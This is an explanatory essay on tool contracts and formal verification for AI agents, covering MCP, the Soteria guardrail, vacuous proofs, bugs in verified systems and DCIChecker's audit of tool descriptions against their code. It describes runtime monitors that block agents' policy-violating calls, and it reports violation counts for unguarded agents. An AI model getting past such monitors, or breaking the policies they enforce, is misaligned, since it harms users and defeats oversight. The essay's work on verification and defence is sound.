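# When the tools and APIs an AI agent uses do not behave as documented

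## Agents, tools and the contracts between them

An AI agent is a language model joined to ordinary software that lets it act outside the conversation, such as by looking up an order, sending an email or moving money. The model only produces text. The program around it, called the agent scaffold, passes it information, runs the actions specified in its output and enforces the developers' rules. Every action goes through a tool, a function or remote service that the scaffold can call for the model. Many tools do little more than call an API (application programming interface), the set of requests that a company's servers accept from other programs.

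A scaffold is a program, so its developers can prove things about it, as engineers have done for compilers and operating-system kernels. They might prove that an airline's agent never cancels a reservation without first checking that the passenger has not already flown. But such a proof assumes that each tool behaves as documented. If the checking tool returns "not flown" for a flight the passenger took yesterday, the agent will cancel the reservation even though the proof is valid.

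Agents once needed separate connecting code for each service they used. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard meant to replace that code. Servers offer tools to agents, each with a name, an input schema and a prose description. The AI company Anthropic launched MCP in November 2024 (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024) and donated it a year later to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation (Model Context Protocol blog, 2025). By then ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that the number of MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 was 98 times the January level.

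### One call from start to finish

An online shop, for example, might let an agent handle complaints. The agent has a tool, refund(order, amount), which pays the customer that amount and returns a confirmation number. Another tool, get_order(order), returns the order's price and the refunds made so far. The shop's owner wants to ensure that total refunds on an order never exceed its price.

A customer writes that one of the two lamps in order 1041 arrived broken and asks for $20 back. The order cost $40, and the shop has already refunded $15 for late delivery.

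Before the model can propose a tool call, the scaffold requests each server's list of tools and sends it to the model, along with the developers' standing instructions and the conversation so far. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) describes this loop in four desktop applications. The model replies with the name of a tool and its arguments, such as "refund" with order 1041 and amount 20, but no money has moved at this point.

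Once the model proposes a call, the scaffold can block it, but scaffolds vary widely in how thoroughly they check calls. By default, the four applications that Li and Gao examined asked the user to confirm each call, but users could turn this off, and none of the applications checked that the tool the model had named was still on the current list. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful system, in which a monitor compares every proposed call with a set of written rules and blocks any call that would break one. For order 1041, such a monitor would calculate that $25 of the price remains and allow the call for $20.

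The request then crosses a network or goes to another program on the same machine. It holds little more than the tool's name and the arguments. The shop's software at the other end might find the order in a database, request a $20 transfer through a payment company, add a line to a ledger and email the customer. The scaffold waits during these steps and has no view of them.

A tool call usually returns a response. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, the result can hold text, structured data, or both. A failure inside the tool, such as a date in the wrong format, belongs in the result, where the model can read it and try again. A request for a tool that does not exist produces a separate protocol-level error. The result also has an error flag, and under the protocol's schema, the scaffold treats the call as successful if the server leaves the flag out. Sometimes no response comes,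 so the specification advises scaffolds to set a time limit on each call.

Finally, the scaffold passes the result to the model as a line of text, such as "Refund issued, confirmation R-7731." The model has no other information about the refund when it writes to the customer.

### What the scaffold and the model can see

An MCP tool definition contains a name, a prose description and an input schema, which is a machine-readable statement of what arguments the tool accepts. The server may add an output schema for the results. Schemas specify the structure of the data. The input schema for refund could require the order to be a string and the amount to be a number, but leave open whether 20 means dollars or cents. An output schema helps a little more because the scaffold can check each reply against it, which catches a missing confirmation number but not a well-formed one for a refund that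 never happened.

The model chooses tools from their descriptions alone and cannot inspect the code that will run. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a visibility gap and illustrates it with a weather tool whose code also saves the city to a usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. All of this may be harmless, but neither the user nor the model could learn about it from the description.

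Stored state is also hidden. The shop's ledger is on the shop's servers, and the agent sees only what get_order returns. Other users are even harder to account for. A shop employee may be refunding order 1041 from an office computer at the same time as the agent. Each looks up the order, finds $25 left to refund, and pays $20, for a total of $40.

The scaffold has somewhat more information than the model. It can log and time every call and detect dropped connections. But these records cover only requests and replies, while the owner's rule is about the refunds themselves.

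### Contracts, frame conditions and divergence

To reason about a tool whose code they cannot read, developers put a tool contract in its place. A contract states what must hold before a call (the precondition) and what will hold after it (the postcondition). The idea is much older than agents. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) takes it from Hoare logic, a 1969 method for proving programs correct, and from the later engineering practice of "design by contract". A full contract also needs a frame condition, the part that covers what the call leaves unchanged. For the refund tool the three parts might read:

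| Part of the contract | For refund(order, amount) |
|---|---|
| Precondition | The order exists, and 0 < amount ≤ price − refunds so far |
| Postcondition | Refunds on the order = refunds before the call + amount, and the caller receives a confirmation number |
| Frame condition | The order's price stays the same, and so do the price and refunds of every other order |

The frame condition matters because software can issue a correct refund and still break a rule by changing something else. Suppose the shop's software, when it refunds a broken lamp, also removes the lamp from the order. The price of order 1041 falls from $40 to $20. Refunds now total $35, which is more than the order's price, so the shop has broken the owner's rule even though the refund was the right amount.

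Published contracts for agent tools tend to specify less than this. He and colleagues give the example of a payment tool whose contract requires a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantees a confirmation ID in return. Such a contract is attractive because a scaffold can check all of it, including whether the reply contains the ID. *ToolGate* (2026) takes a similar approach and discards any result that fails its check. But the owner's rule concerns money, so the contract that protects it has to include a claim about the ledger, which a scaffold cannot verify by inspecting the reply.

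A divergence is any behaviour of the real tool that its contract rules out, so whether a tool diverges depends on the contract as much as on the tool. If the scaffold requests a $30 refund when only $25 remains, it has broken the precondition, and nothing the tool then does counts as a divergence. A vague contract is also hard to diverge from. For example, "Processes a refund" rules out almost no behaviour, which also makes it almost useless in a proof.

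Shi and colleagues count a tool as inconsistent when its actual function differs from the claimed one, or when it has any undisclosed effect. Under this strict definition, a tool is assumed to have no effects beyond those its documentation mentions, which amounts to a frame condition by default. This reading is sensible and probably the only workable one, because documentation rarely lists what a call leaves unchanged. However, the people who wrote the documentation may not have intended it to be read this way.

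### Where contracts come from

Hardly any service publishes a contract in the sense above, so developers piece one together from what they can find. API reference pages are written for human programmers, who fill the gaps with common sense and a few trial calls. Machine-readable schemas are exact but mostly describe the structure of the data. Code comments are often the most detailed source, but many were written as notes to a colleague. MCP descriptions can be those same comments. Shi and colleagues explain that the standard Python kit for MCP servers reuses the comment at the head of a function when the developer supplies no description. If there is no comment either, the tool has no description, as was the case for 2,170 tools in their collection.

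MCP also has a small set of annotations that let a server's author mark a tool as read-only or as idempotent (having the same effect whether carried out once or several times). These annotations are hints rather than binding terms of a contract, and according to the schema they may not describe the tool faithfully. The Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers point out in a March blog post that an author can mark a tool read-only and still have it delete files. They advise that anything whose value depends on an annotation being true should instead be handled in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime.

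He et al. turn such material into contracts in two steps. A language model drafts preconditions, postconditions and rules from a company's policy document and from the tools' type definitions and comments. People then compare the draft with the policy clause by clause and add what is missing. The work took a few hours for each of three sets of test tasks and produced between 24 and 41 formulas per set. While auditing their results, the team still found and corrected rules that they had encoded wrongly. The process is careful, but it compares one document with another. If a comment was already out of date when the contract was drafted, the contract is out of date too, and rereading the policy will not reveal it.

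### Why the model may do anything and the tools may not

Proofs about scaffolds can assume the worst of the model. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) treats it as an "adversarial non-deterministic oracle", which may output anything, including the most damaging request available at each moment. The proof still holds because the model's output is only a request. The model may request $4,000 on order 1041 or a hundred refunds of $20, or it may output unrelated text. The scaffold compares each refund request with what remains of the order's price and rejects any that exceeds it. The developers therefore need to prove only that their check, which is their own code, catches every bad request.

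It matters a good deal that the check is code. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* ranks constraints by who can break them. A constraint that developers only state in the model's instructions fails whenever the model errs or an outsider plants text that leads the model to ignore it, while a constraint that the program checks fails only if the check has a bug.

The Soteria experiments bear this out. On 114 retail tasks with four different models, agents without any guardrail committed between 13 and 25 violations per model. With Soteria there were none for any model, although the share of tasks completed still depended on the model, from 35.1% with the weakest to 90.4% with the strongest. Proving that an agent will also do its job well does require an assumption about the model. *Lean4Agent* (2026), for example, assumes that each step the model performs can meet its own postcondition. In the Soteria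 experiments, He and colleagues judged violations from the record of calls and results, so they would have missed a refund that a service paid twice without reporting it.

If the tools may also do anything at all, then refund(1041, 20) may pay out $2,000, and so may get_order(1041). No check in the scaffold can prevent this, because the check runs before the call and the money moves after it. Only a scaffold that never calls a tool is guaranteed never to cause an excess refund.

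So the proof has to assume something about the tools, and the contract is that assumption. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives its own refund example, in which the agent guarantees to refund only within the authorized limit, assuming that a policy service supplies valid authorization data. In their list of limitations, He and colleagues also state that verification assumes the contracts faithfully model the tools.

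Confinement is a partial solution. The MCP maintainers recommend network controls or a sandbox (a sealed environment that limits what a program can reach) for guaranteeing that a tool cannot leak data. This works well when the tool never needs to do what is forbidden. But a refund tool needs to move money, and a barrier that allows refunds will usually allow a wrong one too.

### Five kinds of divergence

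Real tools depart from their contracts in five main ways, all of which can defeat the shop's rule:

- Undeclared effects: the tool does something beyond what its documentation covers, such as lowering the order's price when it pays the refund.
- Wrong or missing error reports: the service pays the refund and reports a failure, or fails and returns what looks like a success.
- Repeated effects: a reply gets lost, some layer of software sends the request again, and the customer receives $20 twice.
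- Stale reads: get_order returns a total from before the last refund, so the scaffold approves a payment that the order no longer has room for.
- Changes over time: the shop's developers switch the amount from cents to dollars without notice, and a request for 2,000 cents pays out $2,000.

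## How a proof uses a tool contract, and what a false one does to it

A proof uses a tool's contract at the point where the tool returns. From then on, the verifier treats the tool's postcondition as a fact, just like anything the scaffold computed itself, and cannot detect whether it is false. Soteria, the system from He and colleagues whose monitor blocks rule-breaking calls, is a good example because it also proves properties of an agent's plan before the agent calls any tool.

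### How Soteria checks a plan

When a user writes "Cancel reservation RES123", a language model first drafts a plan in a small programming language. The plan is a guarded transition system, a diagram of states (stages of the job) joined by transitions. Each transition makes at most one tool call, and the agent may take it only if its guard, a true-or-false condition on the data collected so far, is true. The simplest cancellation plan looks up the reservation, computes how many hours ago the customer booked, and cancels if the answer is 24 or less. Otherwise, it declines.

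Soteria translates the plan for Dafny, an automatic program verifier. The translation carries a formula Σ, called the symbolic state, from one plan state to the next. Σ describes everything known about the plan's variables at that point. Taking a transition adds its guard g to Σ, and calling a tool with arguments v and result r adds the tool's postcondition Q(v, r). Where two routes meet, Σ becomes the disjunction (logical "or") of the formulas from each route.

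By the time the plan is ready to cancel, Σ contains the postcondition of the lookup, the postcondition of the hours calculation and the guard "hours ≤ 24". Before each tool call, Dafny has to prove

Σ ∧ g ⇒ P(v)

What is known so far, together with the guard, must imply the next tool's precondition P. If it does not, the plan might call the tool with invalid arguments, so Soteria rejects the plan.

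Σ does not record where its facts came from. The scaffold will actually compare the number of hours with 24, but that number comes from a tool, and Σ contains a claim about it only because someone wrote the claim into a contract.

The company's policies concern the order of calls, so the verifier also keeps a log of the calls the plan would have made by each point. At every end state, Dafny must prove each policy from that log. Under the airline's rule about flown flights, for example, the log must contain an earlier call that checked the same reservation. The simple plan above cancels without that check, so the proof fails, and the planner receives the error and can retry up to eight times. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks, the planner produced a verified plan on 65 of 68 occasions when it could use a library of ready-made sub-plans, and on 38 of 60 when it could not.

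### The monitor and the results

Soteria also needs its monitor because the model can depart from a verified plan. The monitor blocks calls that would break a precondition or a policy. It also compares each response with the tool's postcondition and aborts the whole task if they disagree. He and colleagues give the example of a cancellation tool that returns a reservation whose status is not "cancelled". They have the monitor abort because such a response shows that the contracts are wrong, which makes the proof of the plan unreliable too. This is sensible, although the tool has already run by then.

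The retail tasks described earlier came from one of three benchmarks, which had 207 tasks in total. The other two covered airline reservations (50 tasks) and work with files, documents and a terminal (43). The team reports that every run with Soteria conformed to policy on all three benchmarks. The highest conformance rate for any of the alternatives, which included three other guardrail systems, was 93%. Soteria also completed more tasks without a violation than the best alternative in every pairing of model and benchmark, by 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points.

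Soteria's 100% conformance is partly by construction, because the monitor decides which calls to block using the same formulas that define a violation. In the team's breakdown of airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, unverified plans led to 13 violations, verified plans to 10, and verified plans with sub-plans to 12. The count fell to zero only when they switched the monitor on. Soteria also completes more tasks, but the gain varies. When the team repeated the airline test five times with a smaller planning budget, Soteria completed an average of 50.8% of tasks and the best alternative 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Conformance stayed at 100% in all five runs.

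### What a postcondition on replies leaves out

In Soteria's formal definitions, a precondition is a condition on a tool's inputs and a postcondition is a condition on its inputs and outputs. Neither covers the state of the outside world, such as the airline's database, which each call may change. The definitions include that state only for judging whether the agent completed the task.

If the refund tool's postcondition is only "returns a confirmation number", the abort rule won't catch a refund that the shop paid twice or never paid, because the response still satisfies the contract.

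Policies have the same limit. One of the airline formulas, similar to the shop's refund rule, is meant to keep a gift-card payment from exceeding the card's balance. As He and colleagues write it, some earlier lookup of the customer's profile must have returned a balance at least as large as the payment. An agent could look up a $100 card once and then make two $100 bookings, and each would satisfy the formula. The airline's server may well refuse the second booking, but then the server is protecting the balance, not the formula.

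This gap exists in the benchmark that supplied the airline tasks. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, compared simulated tools with their documentation and found that the airline's cancellation tool never releases the seats. The code logs a message saying so, but agents don't see it. The tool returns a properly cancelled reservation, so a contract on its replies would hold on every call even though the seats stayed booked. They also examined a medical benchmark whose tool answers every attempt to write to a patient's record with a message that the request "executed successfully", although no code in the benchmark performs the write.

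### When a proof carries over to the real tool

To put the ledger back into the contract, let s be everything the service stores before a call, x the arguments, s′ what it stores afterwards and y the reply. The contract is then a precondition P(s, x) and a postcondition Q(s, x, s′, y), with the frame condition as part of Q. A safety proof based on this contract carries over to the real tool if the following holds:

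For every s and x that satisfy P(s, x), Q(s, x, s′, y) is true for every s′ and y that the real tool can produce from s and x.

Computer scientists call this relation refinement. The specification allows everything that the implementation can do.

This is enough because the proof then covers every state that a real run of the agent can reach. At the first tool call, the proof has established that P holds, so by the condition the tool's actual outcome is one that Q allows. The proof already covers all of those outcomes. The same reasoning applies at every later call.

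The word "every" makes the condition strict, since an outcome that occurs once in a million calls is enough to break it. The condition is otherwise lenient, and requires nothing of the tool when the caller has broken the precondition. A tool that never replies also satisfies it, so only safety properties carry over ("refunds never exceed the price"), not promises of progress ("the customer eventually gets the money"). The argument also depends on each call starting from the state in which the previous one ended. If a shop employee can refund the same order between calls, the proof has to account for the employee's actions too.

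For ordinary programs, verifiers can check the condition. AdaCore's *How to Write Subprogram Contracts* explains how GNATprove, a verifier for a subset of the Ada language, does this. When GNATprove analyses code that calls a procedure, it assumes the procedure's contract. It verifies that contract when it analyses the procedure itself, so each assumption is also proved. The scaffold's developers can assume a remote tool's contract but cannot verify it this way, because they do not have the tool's code.

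For Soteria, the missing half is the assumption that contracts model the tools faithfully. Formally, this is the refinement condition without s and s′. It is easier to satisfy than the full condition, but less useful to a shop that needs an accurate ledger.

The tool's owner can also make the condition matter less by having the tool check it. Cok and Leino, in *Specifying the boundary between unverified and verified code*, propose a kind of precondition that creates proof obligations for both the caller and the called code. It is modelled on how Java methods validate their own arguments. If the shop's server itself refuses excess refunds, a mistake in the scaffold does no harm.

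### The refund rule, line by line

The shop's rule is simple enough to prove in full. Let p be the order's price in the shop's database and t the total refunded so far. The rule is t ≤ p. When the model requests a refund of amount a, the scaffold calls get_order, which returns p_seen and t_seen, and then calls refund only if a ≤ p_seen − t_seen. According to its documentation, get_order returns the current price and total and changes nothing. The refund tool has the contract given earlier. We assume for now that nobody else is refunding the order.

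1. Before the request, t ≤ p. This is true of a new order, where t = 0.
2. After get_order returns, p_seen = p and t_seen = t, by its contract.
3. The scaffold continues only if 0 < a ≤ p_seen − t_seen, by its own code.
4. Therefore 0 < a ≤ p − t, which is the precondition of refund.
5. After refund returns, the new total is t′ = t + a, by its postcondition.
6. The new price is p′ = p, by its frame condition.
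7. Therefore t′ = t + a ≤ t + (p − t) = p = p′, and the rule still holds.

If the comparison in line 3 fails, the scaffold makes no refund call and nothing changes. Either way, the next request starts from an order that satisfies the rule, so by induction the rule holds after any number of requests. Other orders still satisfy the rule because, by the frame condition, the call does not change them. The $20 request for order 1041 brings the total to $35, which is within the price.

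Lines 2, 5 and 6 rest on the contracts, and everything else is arithmetic or the scaffold's own code. When a tool breaks the refinement condition, one of those three lines becomes false:

| What the tool really does | Statement that becomes false | Order 1041 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| refund pays the $20 twice | t′ = t + a | $55 refunded, price $40 |
| refund pays $20 and takes the lamp off the order | p′ = p | $35 refunded, price $20 |
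| get_order leaves out the last refund, and the customer asks for $30 | t_seen = t | $45 refunded, price $40 |
| refund treats 2,000 cents as $2,000 | t′ = t + a | $2,015 refunded, price $40 |

In each case the proof is still valid, in the sense that its conclusion follows from its premises. Running the verifier again would produce the same approval. The scaffold's code is also as its developers intended, so a review would find nothing to fix.

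A conclusion can still be true when a premise is false. Suppose the shop returns a confirmation number but never pays the customer. Then t′ = t, which contradicts line 5, but the total is still at most the price, so the owner's rule holds. The proof needs only t′ ≤ t + a, and a contract with that weaker claim would still be true if a payment were missing.

Or suppose the shop pays the $20 refund but then reports a failure, and the model requests it again. The scaffold calls get_order, which shows that the shop has already refunded $35, so it refuses the request. A scaffold that kept its own total and counted only confirmed refunds would have paid a second time. Two programs with equally valid proofs can behave quite differently once a contract fails, and the proofs alone don't show this.

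### Contracts that contradict themselves

A false postcondition damages the steps that use it. A contradictory one is worse, because it makes every later step provable, true or not.

Suppose the shop's reference page guarantees that every refund call returns a confirmation number, but its help centre states that calls for more than $500 return no number until a manager approves them. A developer copies both into the contract. After a refund of $600, Σ contains the claims that the reply has a confirmation number and that it has none, which can't both be true. An implication whose left side can never be true counts as true regardless of its right side, so Dafny can now prove Σ ⇒ P for any precondition P. Such proofs are called vacuous, and Dafny can produce them for the claim that refunds never exceed the price and for the claim that 1 = 2.

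*Assume Statements*, part of the manual for the Java verifier OpenJML, gives a small example. A method assumes that i > 0 and then that i < 0. The next line asserts "false", which ought to fail in any program, but the verifier reports no error. The manual adds that contradictions may be harder to spot in practice, since one of the assumptions may come from the method's precondition.

Soteria partly protects against this by requiring Σ to be satisfiable (true under at least one assignment of values) at every state of the plan except the end states. If the contract for the reservation lookup contradicts itself, the next state fails this test and Soteria rejects the plan.

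As He and colleagues describe it, however, the test has gaps. Dafny checks the policies at the end states, and the last call before an end state, such as the cancellation itself, often matters most. If the cancellation tool's contract were contradictory, Dafny would accept even the plan that never checked whether the passenger had flown. The test can also miss a contradiction that arises only for some arguments. When the refund amount is still unknown, refunds under $500 make Σ satisfiable, so the test passes even though the proof for larger refunds is empty. Where two routes meet, the test passes if one is consistent, even if the other is contradictory.

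The monitor catches some of what the test misses. It evaluates policies on actual calls, so it would still block a cancellation that lacked the flown check. No real reply can both have and lack a confirmation number, so the first $600 refund would trigger an abort, though the shop may already have sent the money.

Dafny also has an option that prints a warning whenever the verifier completes a proof without using the statement it was supposed to prove (Dafny, 2023). The example on the project's blog is a search function that, like a remote tool, has a contract but no code to verify. The option could cover Soteria's end states. It would probably not help with the $600 refund, because the proof for smaller amounts does use the statement it is supposed to prove.

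Careful reading is not a reliable substitute for these checks. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 43 software projects with formal specifications and reviewed every specification by hand. One project included a decoder for Base64, which represents binary data as text and uses "=" for padding. One specification required the decoder to recognise "=" as padding, and another required it to reject every character in a range that included "=". The reviewers missed the conflict, but an AI agent found it and proved in one line that no program could satisfy both specifications. The conflict made the task impossible because the specifications were goals. If they had been assumptions about a tool, it would have made every task trivial, because anything can be proved from contradictory assumptions.

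All these checks test for inconsistency, but most false contracts are consistent. For example, "The refund happens exactly once" is satisfiable and passes every test in this section, but it may still be false of the shop's server.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Engineers met this problem well before anyone was verifying agents. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research systems whose developers had written machine-checked proofs of their correctness. IronFleet and Verdi each make a group of servers behave like a single reliable one. Chapar stores data on several servers and guarantees causal consistency, which means anyone who sees an effect can also see its cause. The team read the code, tested it on unreliable networks and disks, and found 16 bugs.

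| Where the bugs were | Number |
|---|---|
| Shim layer, the unverified code that joins the verified program to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| The proved protocols | 0 |

Three of the bugs resemble things that can go wrong with an agent's tools.

Chapar's servers sent each other updates over UDP, a network protocol that may lose a message or deliver it twice. The published algorithm assumed a reliable network, and the servers applied every message that arrived. In the team's test, one client set a value to "NA" and then to "Request". A second client read "Request" and wrote "Reply". The network then delivered the original "NA" message again, and the server applied it over the newer value. A third client could now read the reply but found "NA" in place of the request, which causal consistency rules out. In terms of the refund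 proof, the postcondition described one update, but the real system made two.

Verdi's servers read client requests with recv, a standard operating-system call. The programmers assumed that recv returns a whole request at once, but it may return only part of one. When it did, the server tried to interpret the fragment and crashed. The operating system behaved correctly. The mistake was in the developers' understanding of it, as is often the case when someone pieces a contract together from documentation.

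IronFleet's problem was in the specification. Clients resend a request when they get no answer, so a server must recognise repeats and carry out each request only once. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the feature off, and the program still passed verification. They then combined the specification with that of a simple counter and proved that one request to add 1 could leave the counter at any value. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their understanding of the guarantee did not include exactly-once execution, and they added a comment to the code saying so. Both positions are reasonable, but an application that relied on the usual meaning of the guarantee could have counted wrongly despite the proof.

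Verification tools are ordinary software, and their bugs can cause them to report code as verified when it isn't. IronFleet's build program looked for Dafny's success message and ignored anything after it. If the underlying prover had crashed, the crash notice came after that message, so the build program accepted any code, including code that asserted "false".

On a favourable reading, these results show that the proofs worked. The team spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for protocol bugs, but found none, even though protocols are notoriously hard to implement. In a year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs, they counted 12 protocol bugs. They caution against comparing totals, because those systems are far larger and have many more users, but the absence of protocol bugs is still impressive. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code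 of the three, had no shim-layer bugs either.

On the other reading, the systems failed because their assumptions were false, and users had no reason to care which side of the boundary a bug was on. Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang, and others lost data or returned wrong answers. Chapar's developers responded that causal consistency is guaranteed if the communication properties in their model hold. This is correct, and it is the refinement condition again, but those properties did not hold on the network the servers used.

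The second reading seems more important for agents. The faulty interface code in these systems came to a few hundred lines, and the people who wrote the proofs could read and repair it. An agent's refund tool relies on a payment company, a database and an email service, all of which belong to someone else. Only a small part of such a system is verified, and the proof has to assume the rest.

Fonseca and colleagues concluded that developers should test the assumptions behind a proof, and built a toolkit called PK to do so. PK runs test programs directly against the shim layer, rather than the verified code, while a second program duplicates and reorders network messages, interrupts disk writes and returns spurious errors. It also checks that the verifier rejects programs that ought to fail. To look for gaps in a specification, it disables pieces of the implementation at random and checks whether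 the result still verifies, as IronFleet did after the seven-line change. PK detects 13 of the 16 bugs. The random search can be slow, and for one IronFleet function it needed about 8,000 attempts on average.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (April 2026) shows the same division. It describes an AI agent's attack on a compression program that other AI agents had written and proved correct in the language Lean. In 105 million test runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean proof assumes is correct. It also found a way to crash the program through a file reader that nobody had verified.

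Verifiers can narrow the gap by assuming less about the environment. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes proofs that a program finishes normally on any input under 64 megabytes, whatever response the modelled operating system might give. The model, which covers Linux processes and RISC-V processors, still has to match reality. Anyone who doubts it can check it against Linux's public source code and the published RISC-V standard, whereas a refund API may have only a reference page to check against.

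## Tools that do more or less than their descriptions say

Many MCP servers are open source, so researchers can compare a tool's description with its code. Shi and colleagues did this for thousands of tools. Their results give a rough idea of how often a developer who copies a description into a contract will copy something false.

### A definition and seven subtypes

Shi and colleagues treat a tool as a description paired with code. Φ_claim is the function that the description conveys, and Φ_act is the function that the code performs. Ψ_claim is the set of effects on the environment that the description discloses, and Ψ_act is the set that the code produces when it runs. The tool has a description-code inconsistency if

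Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act or Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim

A tool's functions have to match its description exactly, but its actual effects only need to be among those the description discloses. If a description says a tool may delete temporary files and the code never does, the tool still passes the test for effects. This suits safety proofs, because a proof that allows for a deletion also holds when no deletion happens.

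Verifiers for ordinary programs use a similar rule. A contract for a C function can include an "assigns" clause, which lists the memory locations that the function may change. *Function Contracts for Bounded Model Checking of C Programs* (2026) explains that every location not on the list must keep its value. A verifier that has the code can enforce this by recording the values of unlisted variables at the start and comparing them at the end, or by checking each write against the list.

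The seven subtypes correspond fairly well to the parts of a contract. The examples are from the same paper:

| Subtype | Description | What the code does | Part of the contract that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclaimed function | Search local files by name | Deletes the named file | Postcondition and frame condition |
| Overclaimed function | Search local and cloud files by name | Searches local files only | Postcondition |
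| Undeclared function | Search local files by name | Also searches cloud storage and merges the results | Postcondition, if it allows only local results |
| Ambiguous function | Process local files | Searches local files by name | None, because the description is too vague |
| State mutation | Search local files by name | Also gives every user full access to the folder | Frame condition |
| Data leakage | Search local files by name | Also uploads the search term | Frame condition, if it covers other computers |
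| Resource overconsumption | Search local files by name | First indexes the whole disk | Usually none, unless the index stays on the disk |

A tool that overclaims can be dangerous because the function it lacks may be a safeguard. One real tool in the study submits orders to a currency exchange. According to its description, the user must approve each order first, but the code submits the order immediately. A developer who copied the approval step into a contract could prove that the agent never trades without the user's consent, but the proof would be worthless because the tool skips that step. Another tool is described as running database queries "safely" on a table of salaries, but its code runs any command it receives and saves the changes.

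Undeclared effects are easy to overlook in tools that seem only to read data. The proof of the refund rule depends on get_order not changing the order. Suppose get_order returns the price of order 1041, $40, and then applies a $10 loyalty discount the customer has earned. The scaffold approves the $20 refund based on the old price. Refunds now total $35 on a $30 order, although the refund tool did what its contract requires.

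### How DCIChecker works

Shi and colleagues built a program called DCIChecker to find such cases. A tool's main function is often a few lines long and calls helper functions elsewhere in the project, so DCIChecker first follows these calls up to three levels deep and collects each helper's source code, skipping common utility libraries. It also lists sensitive operations, such as network requests, file deletions and reads of environment variables, where programs often keep passwords.

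DCIChecker then gives the description, the code and the list of subtypes to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It uses a direct prompt to have the model judge whether the description and code are consistent, and a separate reverse prompt to have it judge whether they are inconsistent. If both answers give the same label, including the subtype, DCIChecker accepts it. Otherwise, it uses a third prompt to give the model the reasons behind both answers and have it settle the disagreement.

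The wording of the question greatly affects how many tools are flagged. Human reviewers labelled 400 of the tools and judged 197 to be inconsistent. The team's precision and recall figures imply that the direct prompt alone flagged 97 of the 400, and the reverse prompt alone flagged 250. The two prompts disagreed on 153 tools, which needed arbitration. The combined method got 387 of the 400 right.

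The prompts are narrower than the formal definition. Under them, a change of state counts as an undeclared effect only if the description implies the tool is read-only, and the arbitrator must judge whether an alleged inconsistency is significant or trivial. A refund tool that also removes the lamp from the order would be a borderline case, since nobody expects a refund tool to be read-only. DCIChecker might still flag it for having an undeclared function.

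### How common inconsistencies are

The team collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers, and 17,030 of the tools had a description to check. DCIChecker flagged 1,907 tools, which is 9.9% of the total and 11.2% of those with a description. The flagged tools came from 775 servers (35%), but 60% of them came from the 183 servers with at least three flagged tools each, perhaps because developers repeat their habits from one tool to the next.

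Overclaiming was the most common subtype, at 35.4% of cases. Shi and colleagues suggest that many descriptions include features the developer planned but never built. Undeclared effects made up 24.8% of cases, or about 470 tools, just under 3% of those with a description. The real share is probably higher, because the team counted each tool only under its main subtype, even if it fit others.

The accuracy figures need some care. The reviewers labelled 400 tools, 200 that DCIChecker had flagged as inconsistent and 200 that it had passed. They found that it had wrongly flagged 8 and wrongly passed 5. The paper therefore reports a recall (the share of inconsistent tools that the program finds) of 192 out of 197, or 97%.

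However, half the tools in this sample were flagged. In the full collection, there were about eight unflagged tools for every flagged one, so the misses matter far more. Applying the error rates from the sample to the whole collection gives a different result:

| | Flagged tools | Unflagged tools |
|---|---|---|
| Number with a description | 1,907 | 15,123 |
| Inconsistent in the sample | 192 of 200 (96%) | 5 of 200 (2.5%) |
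| Estimated number inconsistent | 1,831 | 378 |

An estimated 2,209 of the 17,030 tools, or about 13%, are inconsistent. DCIChecker found 1,831 of them, so its recall on the real collection is about 83%.

This calculation assumes that the team drew each group of 200 at random and that the human labels are correct. It also depends heavily on the five misses. A 95% confidence interval for 5 in 200 runs from roughly 0.8% to 5.7%, or between 120 and 870 missed tools. Recall could therefore range from 68% to 94%, and prevalence from 11.5% to 16%. The true uncertainty is larger, because tools from the same server tend to share faults and so are not independent.

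The correction strengthens the paper's main finding, since inconsistency would be somewhat more common than reported. But it also means a clean result from DCIChecker is weaker evidence than the 97% suggests. About one unflagged tool in 40 would still be inconsistent.

### What reading the code cannot reveal

DCIChecker handles only Python, the language of nearly 40% of working MCP servers. It also doesn't run the code, so it can be wrong about behaviour that depends on settings or data.

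A more serious limit for contracts is that DCIChecker cannot inspect the remote services that the code calls. Of the 7,562 sensitive operations it listed, 3,606 were network requests. If the refund tool's code sends a correct request to a payment company, the description and the code are consistent, regardless of what the payment company does next. The study therefore measures how well descriptions match the connecting code, which is often a thin layer over someone else's API.

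Running a tool can reveal effects that are hard to find by reading. In *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026), a sandbox recorded outgoing network traffic in nine of 33 runs, and in four of these the tools' metadata had not declared any. In 14 other runs, the metadata declared network access but the sandbox recorded none, because those runs had not executed that part of the code. The absence of traffic in one run is therefore only weak evidence that a tool does not use the network.

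### Which undisclosed effects matter

Estimates of undisclosed behaviour also depend on how much detail a description should contain. In *Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) addressed this question for agent skills, which are folders of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task requires them. The team examined 4,556 skills that contained code, looking only at security-relevant operations.

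A skill counted as inconsistent if its code went beyond the scope of its description, as 428 skills (9.4%) did. Another 1,106 (24.3%) fell into a milder category, where the code was more specific than the description but stayed within its scope. For example, a skill described as producing a summary report might save it to a particular file.

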